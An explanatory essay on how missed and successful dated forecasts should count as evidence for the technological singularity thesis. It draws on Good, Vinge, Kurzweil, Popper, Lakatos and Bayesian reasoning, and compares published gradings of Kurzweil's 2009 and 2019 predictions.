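# Specific forecasts and underlying trends as evidence in the debate over the technological singularity

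## What does the singularity thesis claim?

The singularity thesis is the claim that accelerating progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), will lead to a technological singularity. This is a hypothetical period in which machines become far more intelligent than people and technology changes faster than people can foresee or control. In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite and the usual equations stop working. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to human history in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled him saying that technical progress was approaching an "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but thought von Neumann was still referring to ordinary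 progress rather than superhuman intelligence.

Advocates of the thesis have predicted many dates for the singularity, some of which have passed without it. Critics count these misses against the thesis, while advocates answer that the trends behind the dates still hold. A trend is a regular pattern in a measured quantity over time, such as the computing power that a dollar buys. Extrapolation means extending a trend beyond the data it was fitted to. A dated forecast is a prediction that a specific event will happen by a specific time. Such a forecast is settled by its date, while a trend can be checked year after year. Many of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about exactly what qualifies as AGI, so a forecast of it is clear only when read with the forecaster's own definition.

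### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good stated the idea most compactly in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuits, but he declined to guess how later ones would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

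Good's argument does not depend on a trend or a date. He assumes the machine already exists and works out what would follow, though he also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. The argument does depend on how much each generation of machines improves on the last, and he had no numbers for that. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, their sum (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on) would never pass 2, and the explosion would level off.

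Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, emphasized the limits of prediction. He argued that once something more intelligent than people drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include creating still more intelligent things in even less time. He compared the change to the arrival of humans, who can test solutions in their heads, often thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them through survival and death. A similar jump beyond human intelligence, he argued, would bring the world to a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought AI might lead there, but so might computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain.

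Unlike Good, Vinge based his forecast on a measured trend. All the routes except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, and hardware had improved steadily for decades. Mainly for that reason, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. If the singularity were not going to happen, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work, and the runaway would never start.

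The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil puts acceleration at the centre of the thesis. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and he expected people to go through it by merging with their machines. He bases this forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he introduced in a 1999 book and set out at length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001).

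Under the law, the rate of progress rises with the progress already made, because people use the tools of one stage to build the tools of the next. Kurzweil's short statement of the law in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) gives the example of computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, and they now design new ones on computers that work out many of the details. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, which raises the growth rate itself.

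Kurzweil grants that no single technology can sustain exponential growth. Each method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a levelling off as the method nears its limits. Shrinking the transistors on a flat chip is one such method, and he expected it to run out no later than 2019. He claims that when one method runs out, a new one takes over and follows its own S-curve, and that the successive S-curves add up to unbroken exponential growth. As evidence he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, which span five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar kept rising through every change of method. The time it took to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year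 by the time he wrote. He named three-dimensional circuits as the sixth method.

Four transitions in one industry are a small sample from which to infer a law, and the plot does not show that a successor must be ready when the old method reaches its limits. Kurzweil answers that technological evolution draws on resources with no near limit, namely the growing store of earlier designs and the variety that human ingenuity and changing markets supply. That is a good reason to expect people to keep looking for a successor, but a weaker reason to expect them to find one by then.

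Kurzweil also put the law into a simple mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power that a dollar buys, and N the spending on computation. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computation in use, N × V. Together the assumptions give

dW/dt = k · N · W

where k is a constant. With steady spending, knowledge grows by the same percentage every year, and so does computing power per dollar. If spending grows exponentially as well, the percentage itself grows exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. A good deal hangs on the assumption about how knowledge accumulates. Suppose that knowledge grew only with the square root of the computation in use, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. With steady spending, the same model would then give growth in proportion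 to the square of time, which is far slower than exponential.

### Exponential growth and faster growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 8 after three years and 1,024 after ten, while one that starts at 1 and adds 1 every year reaches 11 after ten. The difference is easy to miss early on. Kurzweil tells of a lake owner who goes on holiday when he sees lily pads on less than 1 percent of the water, although about seven more doublings will cover the lake. Advocates use such examples to argue that decades of unimpressive results do not mean that later progress will be slow.

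In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks, and different patterns of shrinking can lead to very different outcomes. The quantities in this table all start at 1 and reach 2 after eight years.

| Years elapsed | Linear: adds 1 every 8 years | Exponential: doubles every 8 years | Double exponential: the pace of doubling itself doubles every 8 years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
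|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 14 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 15 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 16 | 3 | 4 | 8 | no finite value |

Only hyperbolic growth has a singularity in the mathematical sense. If the first doubling takes 8 years, the next takes 4, then 2, then 1, and so on. These intervals add up to 16 years, so the quantity would double infinitely many times before year 16. A double exponential is finite at every date. Kurzweil's curves also stay finite, and he writes that the growth rates will look infinite only to people with unenhanced minds. His "Singularity" is therefore a metaphor, and writers disagree about its source. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, traces the name to a mathematical function that approaches infinity. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces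 it to black holes and the horizon around them, past which nobody outside can see.

The difference between these curves also matters for judging objections. Kurzweil wrote that the whole twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, that another twenty years' worth would take only fourteen years, and that the next would take seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, extends this series and finds that it soon becomes absurd. That would be true if the intervals kept halving, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on adds up to 28 years, which would put infinite progress in 2028. But Kurzweil's stated rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which gives intervals of roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These keep shrinking, but their sum has no finite limit. The correction doesn't affect Bess's broader point that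 exponential growth is unsustainable in practice.

### Four claims inside one forecast

A sentence such as "the singularity will come in 2045" combines four claims that need different evidence. The trend claim is that some measured quantity, usually computing power per dollar, grows exponentially and will continue to. The linking claim is that this growth will yield general intelligence in machines. The feedback claim is that such machines will then speed up the development of their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The date claim is that the singularity will come in a particular year.

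People can accept some of these claims and reject others. Good argued almost entirely for the feedback claim. An engineer may accept every point on Kurzweil's plot and still doubt that faster chips lead to minds. Kurzweil calls hardware with the brain's capacity a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He therefore makes a separate forecast that brain scanning will improve fast enough for scientists to work out the brain's methods and copy them in software by the mid-2020s.

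Ray Kurzweil expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He estimates the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He then uses the trend in the price of computing to predict when that much capacity will be cheap. He expects software modelled on the brain to produce human-level machines by 2029, and these machines to go on to improve their own designs.

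If 2045 passes without a singularity, the missed date alone will not show which part of the thesis was wrong. Chips may have stopped getting cheaper, which would make the trend claim wrong. Chips may have improved on schedule while nobody found the software, or the brain may do far more computation than Kurzweil estimated. In either case, the error would be in the link between computing power and human-level machine intelligence. Human-level machines may exist but speed up research only a little, because experiments still take as long as they did before. Or the thesis may be wrong only about the timing.

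Even with the same hardware trend, different estimates of the brain's computing capacity can move the predicted date by decades. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which a minority of the participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which Vinge reckoned could widen the gap to a factor of ten billion. The difference between the two figures is about 23 doublings, which would take 23 years if computing power doubles every year and 46 if it doubles every two. Kurzweil offers the reassurance that an error of several orders of magnitude in the estimate shifts his dates by relatively few years.

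### The dispute over whether the subject is legitimate

Eden, who edited a 2013 collection of essays on the singularity, each with a reply from a known critic, reports that opponents dismiss the thesis as speculative, empirically unsound or even pseudo-scientific. Many regard it as a religious idea presented in technical terms, a view summed up in the mocking phrase "rapture of the nerds". Kurzweil's promise that people will be able to live as long as they want reinforces the comparison.

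A more serious complaint, made in *Machines of Loving Grace*, is that Kurzweil treats an exponential trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. The handover step in his law makes this complaint harder to answer, because a defender can describe any levelling-off as the pause between one method and the next, so no slowdown of ordinary length would count against the law. The complaint applies less to Vinge, who named a range of years and said what the hardware curves would look like if he was wrong.

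Eden thinks the subject deserves serious study, so he is not a neutral source. He complains, with some justice, that critics often attack the plots of films about robot uprisings instead of researchers' arguments. But he concedes that by 2009 his own group could not settle whether the objections succeeded, because nobody had made clear which arguments they addressed. Accounts of the singularity differed on its causes and timescale, on whether it was an event or a period, and on whether the superior minds would be machines or enhanced people. Eden found that the careful versions share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity (a turning point in history beyond which people cannot foresee events). He still separates a singularity of machines, which writers mostly describe as a danger, from one of enhanced humans, which they mostly describe as salvation.

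Even with these shared features, it is unclear what counts as a singularity. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but he denies that its arrival would be more important than earlier steps in cosmic evolution, so Eden counts him among the critics. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate, says that the mathematics contains no break and that the rupture lies in how people will experience the change. AGI also lacks a clear boundary, because researchers define it by comparison with human intelligence and have no agreed way to measure intelligence in machines. When Sam Altman of OpenAI and the entrepreneur Elon Musk declared in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, there was no accepted definition for checking their claim.

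## How much does a missed forecast count against the thesis?

The singularity has no accepted definition, so it is hard to say what would show that the thesis is false. In the lecture *Science* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper treated this as the main question to ask of any theory. A theory is falsifiable if some conceivable observation would contradict it. Popper thought that a good scientific theory rules out certain events, and that it is better the more it rules out.

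Popper came to this view in Vienna in 1919, when he compared Einstein's theory of gravitation with the theories of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars close to the sun in the sky should appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and the theory would have failed if they had clearly found no shift. Popper saw no such risk in Adler's theory. He once described a child's case to Adler, who immediately explained it by feelings of inferiority without having seen the child. Popper concluded that people can find confirmations for nearly any theory if they look for them. He argued that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that someone who did not hold the theory would have expected a different result.

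The general form of the singularity thesis does badly by this standard. It sets no date, so the passing of a given year can't contradict it. It also leaves the pace open, since Eden found that the turning point lasts a few hours in some accounts and decades in others. Versions with dates rule out much more. Vinge risked being wrong when he named 2030 as his latest likely date. Popper called it a "soothsayer's trick" to predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail. Advocates who name dates avoid that charge, though they are sometimes wrong in public.

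Popper was asking whether a theory is scientific, not whether it is true. He accepted that science often errs and that pseudo-science may stumble on the truth. An untestable version of the singularity thesis could therefore be correct, but the fact that nothing has refuted it so far would be no reason to believe it. Popper also saw that supporters can always save a failed theory by adding an assumption or reinterpreting it, and he accused Marx's followers of doing so. He thought this lowers a theory's scientific status.

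### A failed forecast refutes a bundle of premises

Popper's account makes refutation look simpler than it usually is. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already argued that no hypothesis yields a prediction by itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. Scientists also need auxiliary assumptions, which are the extra premises that connect a general claim to a specific observation. The logic of a missed forecast is therefore as follows:

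1. If the thesis and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, the event will happen by the stated date.
2. The event does not happen by that date.
3. Therefore the thesis and the auxiliary assumptions are not all true.

This argument doesn't show which premise is false. Imre Lakatos (1968) discusses an example from chemistry in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. William Prout's theory implied that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.5, which seemed to refute him. But the measurement counted against Prout only if the chlorine was a single pure substance, which chemists assumed because they trusted their methods of purification. The assumption was false, because ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37.

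A missed 2045 date would leave the same uncertainty about Kurzweil's premises. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that some of these premises are easy to overlook. An expert may base the date on Moore's law, the well-supported observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but still rely on personal judgement about how much computing power AI requires. They recommend stating such assumptions explicitly, because the actual disagreement is often about them.

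The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine problem. Quine argued that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs. Someone who is certain that there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none could decide that they are on the wrong street or even hallucinating. Quine did not think that all these responses were equally reasonable. The philosopher Larry Laudan, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argues that some writers start from the modest claim that logic alone does not settle which belief to give up, and move to the much stronger claim that evidence cannot settle it either. An advocate of the singularity can fairly say that a missed date does not strictly refute the thesis, but the miss can still make the thesis less likely.

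### When may an advocate blame an auxiliary assumption?

Astronomers twice tried to explain a failed prediction of Newton's theory by proposing an undiscovered planet, and the explanation worked only once. In the nineteenth century, Uranus did not follow the orbit they had calculated from the theory. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led them to Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from their calculations, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Nobody found it, and the discrepancy remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

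Lakatos wanted a rule that would separate good repairs to a theory from bad ones. He judged series of theories, which he called research programmes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes a programme as having a hard core of central claims, which researchers decide to keep, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. Lakatos thought scientists were often right to protect the hard core. Copernicus's claim that the earth goes round the sun implied that nearby stars should seem to shift during the year, but the shift was too small to detect until astronomers had better instruments in 1838, nearly three centuries later.

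A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something new and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the repairs predict nothing new, or if the new predictions keep failing. A prediction counts as new only if neither rival theories nor conventional wisdom had already led people to expect it. By this test, the search for Neptune was a success for Newton's programme. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, whose supporters had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society. After it happened in Russia instead, they explained why. Lakatos was harshest about repairs that only reinterpret words, so that the theory rules out less than before. An advocate who responded to a missed AGI date by loosening the definition of AGI would be making this kind of repair.

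Suppose 2029 passes without human-level AI, and an advocate of Kurzweil's forecast replies that the brain does a thousand times as much computation as Kurzweil estimated. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the date would move to about 2039 if computing power per dollar doubles every year. If the new estimate has no other consequences, the advocate has only gained ten years. The repair would be progressive if the estimate also implied something that people could check sooner, that critics did not expect, and that turned out to be right. For instance, it might imply how much computing power a machine needs to match people at a particular skill.

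This test has limits. Its result often comes late. Vulcan, for example, was a reasonable guess until astronomers had looked for it. The result can also change, because Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme may recover. And a successful repair does not prove the hard core, just as the discovery of Neptune did not prove Newton's theory.

It is also unclear whether critics need a theory of their own. In the 1968 paper, Lakatos wrote that scientists should not eliminate a theory until they have accepted a better one. That rule would favour advocates of the singularity, because many critics offer no rival account of where technology is heading. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos probably did not hold to the rule in every case, since he seemed to think people could give up Marxism without a progressive rival. Allowing such exceptions is more sensible for long-range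 forecasts, because a person can find the case for a singularity too weak without having a view about what will happen instead.

### How much should belief change after a miss?

Lakatos's test separates good repairs from bad ones, but it does not give the size of the damage. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for revising beliefs when new evidence arrives, does. Let T be the claim that the thesis is true and M the observation that a forecast missed. P(T) is the probability that someone gives the thesis beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. P(M | T) is the probability of a miss if the thesis is true, and P(M | not T) is its probability if the thesis is false. The probability of the thesis after the miss is

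P(T | M) = P(M | T) × P(T) / [P(M | T) × P(T) + P(M | not T) × P(not T)]

Take someone with a prior of 0.30, and a forecast that the singularity itself will arrive by a certain year. If the thesis is false, the forecast is certain to miss. Suppose that the forecaster chose an early date, so that a miss was 80% likely even if the thesis is true. The person's belief should then fall only slightly:

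(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.94 ≈ 0.26

If the thesis had made a miss only 20% likely, the same calculation gives 0.06 / 0.76, or about 0.08. The prior is the same in both cases, but the second miss counts far more against the thesis because the thesis gave much stronger reason to expect a hit.

The calculation is easier to repeat with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, and the ratios for independent pieces of evidence can be multiplied together. If five independent misses were each 80% likely under the thesis and certain without it, their combined ratio is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Together they lower a prior of 0.30 (odds of 3 to 7) to about 0.12, although each miss alone would have little effect.

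Several misses count less against the thesis when they have the same cause. Suppose five forecasters all rely on one estimate of the brain's computing capacity. If the thesis is true, there is a 60% chance that the estimate is too low, in which case all five will miss. There is a 40% chance that it is right, in which case each forecast independently has a 50% chance of missing for some other reason. Each forecast is still 80% likely to miss, but the chance that all five miss is about 61%, compared with 33% if the misses were independent. Belief in the thesis therefore falls only to about 0.21. If the thesis is true, the five misses make it about 98% likely that the shared estimate was too low.

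| Observation | Probability if the thesis is true | Probability if it is false | Belief afterwards, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One miss, cautious forecast | 0.80 | 1 | 0.26 |
| One miss, confident forecast | 0.20 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Five independent misses, cautious forecasts | 0.33 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Five misses, mostly from one shared error | 0.61 | 1 | 0.21 |
| One hit that most critics also expected | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
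| One hit that few critics expected | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

These numbers are only illustrations, and people mostly disagree about what the numbers should be. The probability of a miss if the thesis is true is especially hard to settle, because it depends on the auxiliary assumptions. Suppose a forecast will come true only if the thesis and one auxiliary assumption are both right, and everyone gives the assumption a 50% chance. After a miss, an advocate who was 90% sure of the thesis should be about 82% sure, and should lower the assumption's probability to about 9%. A sceptic who gave the thesis a 10% chance should now give it about 5%, but should lower the assumption's probability only to about 47%. Both have applied the same rule to the same evidence, so the advocate can reasonably blame the assumption even though the sceptic has little reason to.

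The advocate can reason this way only because the assumption was in doubt before the date passed. An advocate who had been 95% sure of the assumption would have to lower their confidence in the thesis from 90% to about 31%. People who present a date as nearly certain cannot say after it passes that one of the premises was always a guess. Armstrong and colleagues point out that exposing hidden assumptions usually makes a forecast less certain, since it no longer covers futures in which the assumptions fail. A less certain forecast is less impressive, but a miss counts less against the thesis.

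### How much do successful forecasts count?

Advocates also point to forecasts that came true, and the same formula applies to them. Most concern steps on the way to a singularity, such as cheaper computers or better speech recognition, which could happen even if the thesis is false. Suppose a hit was 90% likely if the thesis is true and 80% likely if it is false. Belief then rises from 0.30 to only about 0.33. If the second figure were 10% instead, belief would rise to about 0.79. The forecast that computers would keep getting faster was probably closer to the first case, because many engineers with no interest in the singularity expected it too.

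This is why Popper asked for risky predictions and Lakatos for new ones. Both wanted predictions of things that people who reject the theory should not have expected. Neptune's discovery was impressive because astronomers found the planet within one degree of where the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. The known planets all lie in a narrow band around the sky, and a random point along that band would come that close only about once in 180 tries.

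A forecast's failure can lower belief in the thesis a lot even if its success would raise it only a little. In the case where a hit was 90% likely if the thesis is true and 80% likely if it is false, a miss was 10% likely if it is true and 20% likely if it is false. A miss would therefore halve the odds on the thesis and lower belief in it from 0.30 to about 0.18. Steady progress in computing is only weak evidence for a singularity, but a long halt would be stronger evidence against it.

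### "They have always been wrong" and "only the timing was off"

Until a singularity happens, every forecast date that has passed is a miss, and forecasts for later dates can't yet be scored. Both sides should therefore expect a record without a single hit. Critics often say that people who predict the singularity have always been wrong, which would still be true on the day before one occurred. How much the misses count against the thesis depends on how probable a singularity in the years that have passed was under the thesis.

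Time without a singularity counts against the thesis, but slowly at first if the predicted dates were spread widely. Suppose that in 2000 someone thought there was a 30% chance of a singularity within the century and, assuming it would happen, considered each decade equally likely. Three of the ten decades will have passed by the end of 2030, so even if the thesis is true, there was a 70% chance that the singularity would come later. If it hasn't happened by then, the person's estimate should fall from 30% to about 23%. By the end of 2080, the chance of it coming later if the thesis is true would be only 20%, and if it still hadn't happened, the estimate should have fallen to about 8%.

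Missed forecasts count strongly against the thesis when they were confident, differed in their assumptions and followed from the thesis. They count much less when they were tentative or when many of them repeated one person's calculation. A fair assessment also has to cover the whole record, because a list of famous failures leaves out the people who named later dates or none.

When a forecast is missed, advocates usually reply that only the timing was off. This reply works better for some versions of the thesis than for others. Good's argument includes no date, so a delay does little to weaken it. Kurzweil's version is largely a claim about the rate of progress, and a delay is direct evidence about that rate. If a step he expected to take ten years takes twenty, he may still be right about the direction of change, but he was wrong about its speed, which is central to his case.

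An advocate can reasonably blame the timing if they said in advance which assumption was doubtful and separate evidence shows that it failed. The size of the error should also determine the new date. If a forecast needed ten doublings of computing power at one a year, and each doubling takes eighteen months instead, the event should arrive five years late. An advocate who then asks for twenty more years needs another reason. Blaming the timing fails as a defense when the advocate moves the date only because time has passed. If ten years pass and the predicted date also moves by ten years, the event is no closer, and no number of such delays would count against the thesis.

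Changing a forecast before its date arrives is different from missing it. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, has had its forecast changed in this way. Forecasters should revise their dates as they learn more, but the earlier forecast still belongs in the record with the probability they gave it at the time. Otherwise, they could escape every miss by revising shortly beforehand.

### Evidence about the forecaster

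A miss can be strong evidence about the forecaster even when it is weak evidence about the thesis. Suppose a forecaster is either reliable, so that 80% of their confident predictions come true, or overconfident, so that only 40% do. If both seem equally likely at the start, one miss cuts the chance that the forecaster is reliable from 50% to 25%. Three independent misses cut it to about 4%, even if none of the predictions had anything to do with the singularity.

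How much a missed forecast should lower someone's belief in the thesis depends on why they believed it. Suppose a reader would have given the thesis a probability of 0.20 on the published evidence, but gave it 0.30 because a well-known inventor was confident. If the inventor proves unreliable, the reader should move back towards 0.20 but not below it, because the inventor's unreliability is not evidence against the thesis. A reader who relied only on measured prices of computer chips has no reason to change their estimate.

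Most forecasts of AI combine evidence that anyone can check with judgement that readers have to take on trust. Anyone can check Kurzweil's claims about the price of computing power, but his claim that a certain amount of it will produce human-level intelligence rests largely on his judgement, so his record as a forecaster matters more for that claim. Armstrong and colleagues consider a forecaster more trustworthy if he has a good track record and is willing to make clear predictions that could fail. They report that volunteers who checked Kurzweil's earlier predictions found them surprisingly good. They also report that his own grading of those predictions was very inaccurate, and they think this casts some doubt on his later predictions.

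Even a good forecasting record may not carry over to the singularity. Armstrong and colleagues review research on expert judgement, which finds that the type of task matters more than other factors. Experts do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback and badly on unique problems where feedback is slow or absent. Someone who predicts consumer electronics a few years ahead can learn from mistakes, but nobody has had practice predicting a singularity.

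Reputation can mislead in the other direction too. When a prediction comes from someone outside the field, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber had made it, and checking whether it seems any more or less convincing.

Early AI research shows why it helps to judge a forecaster and a thesis separately. In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They predicted that ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts. They had greatly underestimated the difficulty of these problems, but their mistake was hardly evidence against the conjecture,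 which did not depend on how long the work would take.

Ten years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. He had no background in AI, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that by any reasonable measure the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable. His success showed good judgement about 1960s AI research, but it is much weaker evidence about whether machines can ever match people.

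## How accurate were Kurzweil's dated predictions?

Kurzweil says 86% of his predictions for 2009 were right. Others who have graded his predictions put the figure between 7% and 50%. Most of the dispute is about *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The first two of those years have passed, so readers can check his predictions for them.

### The scores

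The 86% accuracy figure comes from Kurzweil's own review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He judged 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that a prediction had not come true by the end of 2009 but probably would within a couple of years. If those 12 are not counted as correct, his score is 78%.

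Kurzweil had given a higher figure a few months earlier, after the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the predictions for 2009 looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions, of which 102 (94.4%) were correct or essentially correct. The science journalist John Rennie examined that claim in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), though he did not score the predictions himself. He argued that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal, and that most of his predictions had so many loopholes that they were nearly unfalsifiable.

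Stuart Armstrong looked for more independent judges. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he asked volunteers to rate 172 statements about 2009 from the book as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or to say that they could not decide. Nine people took part, and one rated all 172. Malo Bourgon ran a separate assessment with volunteers from the site Youtopia, who judged the statements more harshly.

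In 2020, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019 in the same way, making 3,078 ratings in all. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The 2025 essay *Halfway to the Singularity* combines these into 24% accurate and 67% false. These percentages are shares of the volunteers' ratings, though both sources describe them as shares of Kurzweil's predictions. A statement that half the volunteers called true and half called false counts equally towards both totals. The 42% and 46% in Armstrong's results for 2009 are also shares of ratings.

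The lowest score comes from the programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86% figure in an article and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded that list and found 7% of the predictions accurate.

| Assessment | Predictions | Judges | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
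|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Kurzweil | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% |
| *Assessing Kurzweil*, main group | 172 for 2009 | 9 volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| *Assessing Kurzweil*, Youtopia group | 172 for 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| Follow-up in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |
| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list | Luu | 7% | – |

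### Why the scores differ

Luu's 7% and Kurzweil's 86% differ partly because they cover different sets of predictions, so both could in principle be accurate. Kurzweil complains that his critics pick out the failures. He says one critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and left out nearly all of the 127 that he counts as right. This is a fair objection to a short list of failures, and it also applies to some extent to Luu's score, because Wikipedia's editors chose the list of predictions.

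Grading everything in a chapter avoids that problem but gives dull statements the same weight as bold ones. Of the 105 statements about 2019, the one the volunteers rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Kurzweil deserves credit for it, since many people in 1999 hoped for better. But he was predicting that something would stay the same, so his being right is hardly evidence that technology is accelerating.

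The assessors also disagreed about how many predictions the book contains. Kurzweil first counted 108 for 2009 and later 147, while Armstrong counted 172. Splitting a passage into separate predictions can raise or lower the forecaster's score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one right out of two even though the only interesting part of the forecast had failed. In other passages, the later statements depend on the first. If the first is wrong, an assessor who splits the passage into four predictions counts four misses, while one who keeps it whole counts one.

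Kurzweil's own review shows how arbitrary the divisions can be. In the book's section on computers, he predicted that people would create most text with dictation software, and he graded this "partially correct". He made nearly the same prediction in the section on education but graded it "wrong".

Vague wording caused the sharpest disagreements. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be in common use by 2009. He told Anissimov that many if not most semiconductors were already three-dimensional. Rennie replied that they were a niche product, and cited a market survey that expected them to reach about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. In his October review, Kurzweil claimed only that most chips for image sensors and microscopic mechanical devices were three-dimensional. He quoted a forecast of 6% of the semiconductor market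 by 2015, but still graded the prediction "correct". Rennie's argument is stronger, because a technology that analysts expected to reach 6% of the market by 2015 was not in common use in 2009.

Translating telephones are a closer case. Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly use them for many pairs of languages. He admits that nobody was selling one in June 2009, but says that several phone apps could translate speech by December, and that one became the most popular iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. He adds that "commonly used" does not mean ubiquitous. Rennie was unconvinced by a defence that relied on apps released in the last weeks of the decade. A few months of sales can't show that people commonly used the apps, but they do show that Kurzweil was close on when the product would appear.

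Kurzweil's literal reading of his predictions is most convincing for eyeglasses with built-in displays. He had written only that such displays "are also used", and some military units did use them. Rennie calls this kind of defence lawyerly, but it fits what Kurzweil wrote. However, Kurzweil doesn't read all his predictions so strictly. He predicted that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images, and graded this "correct" while noting that most American wireless carriers did not yet offer mobile video calls.

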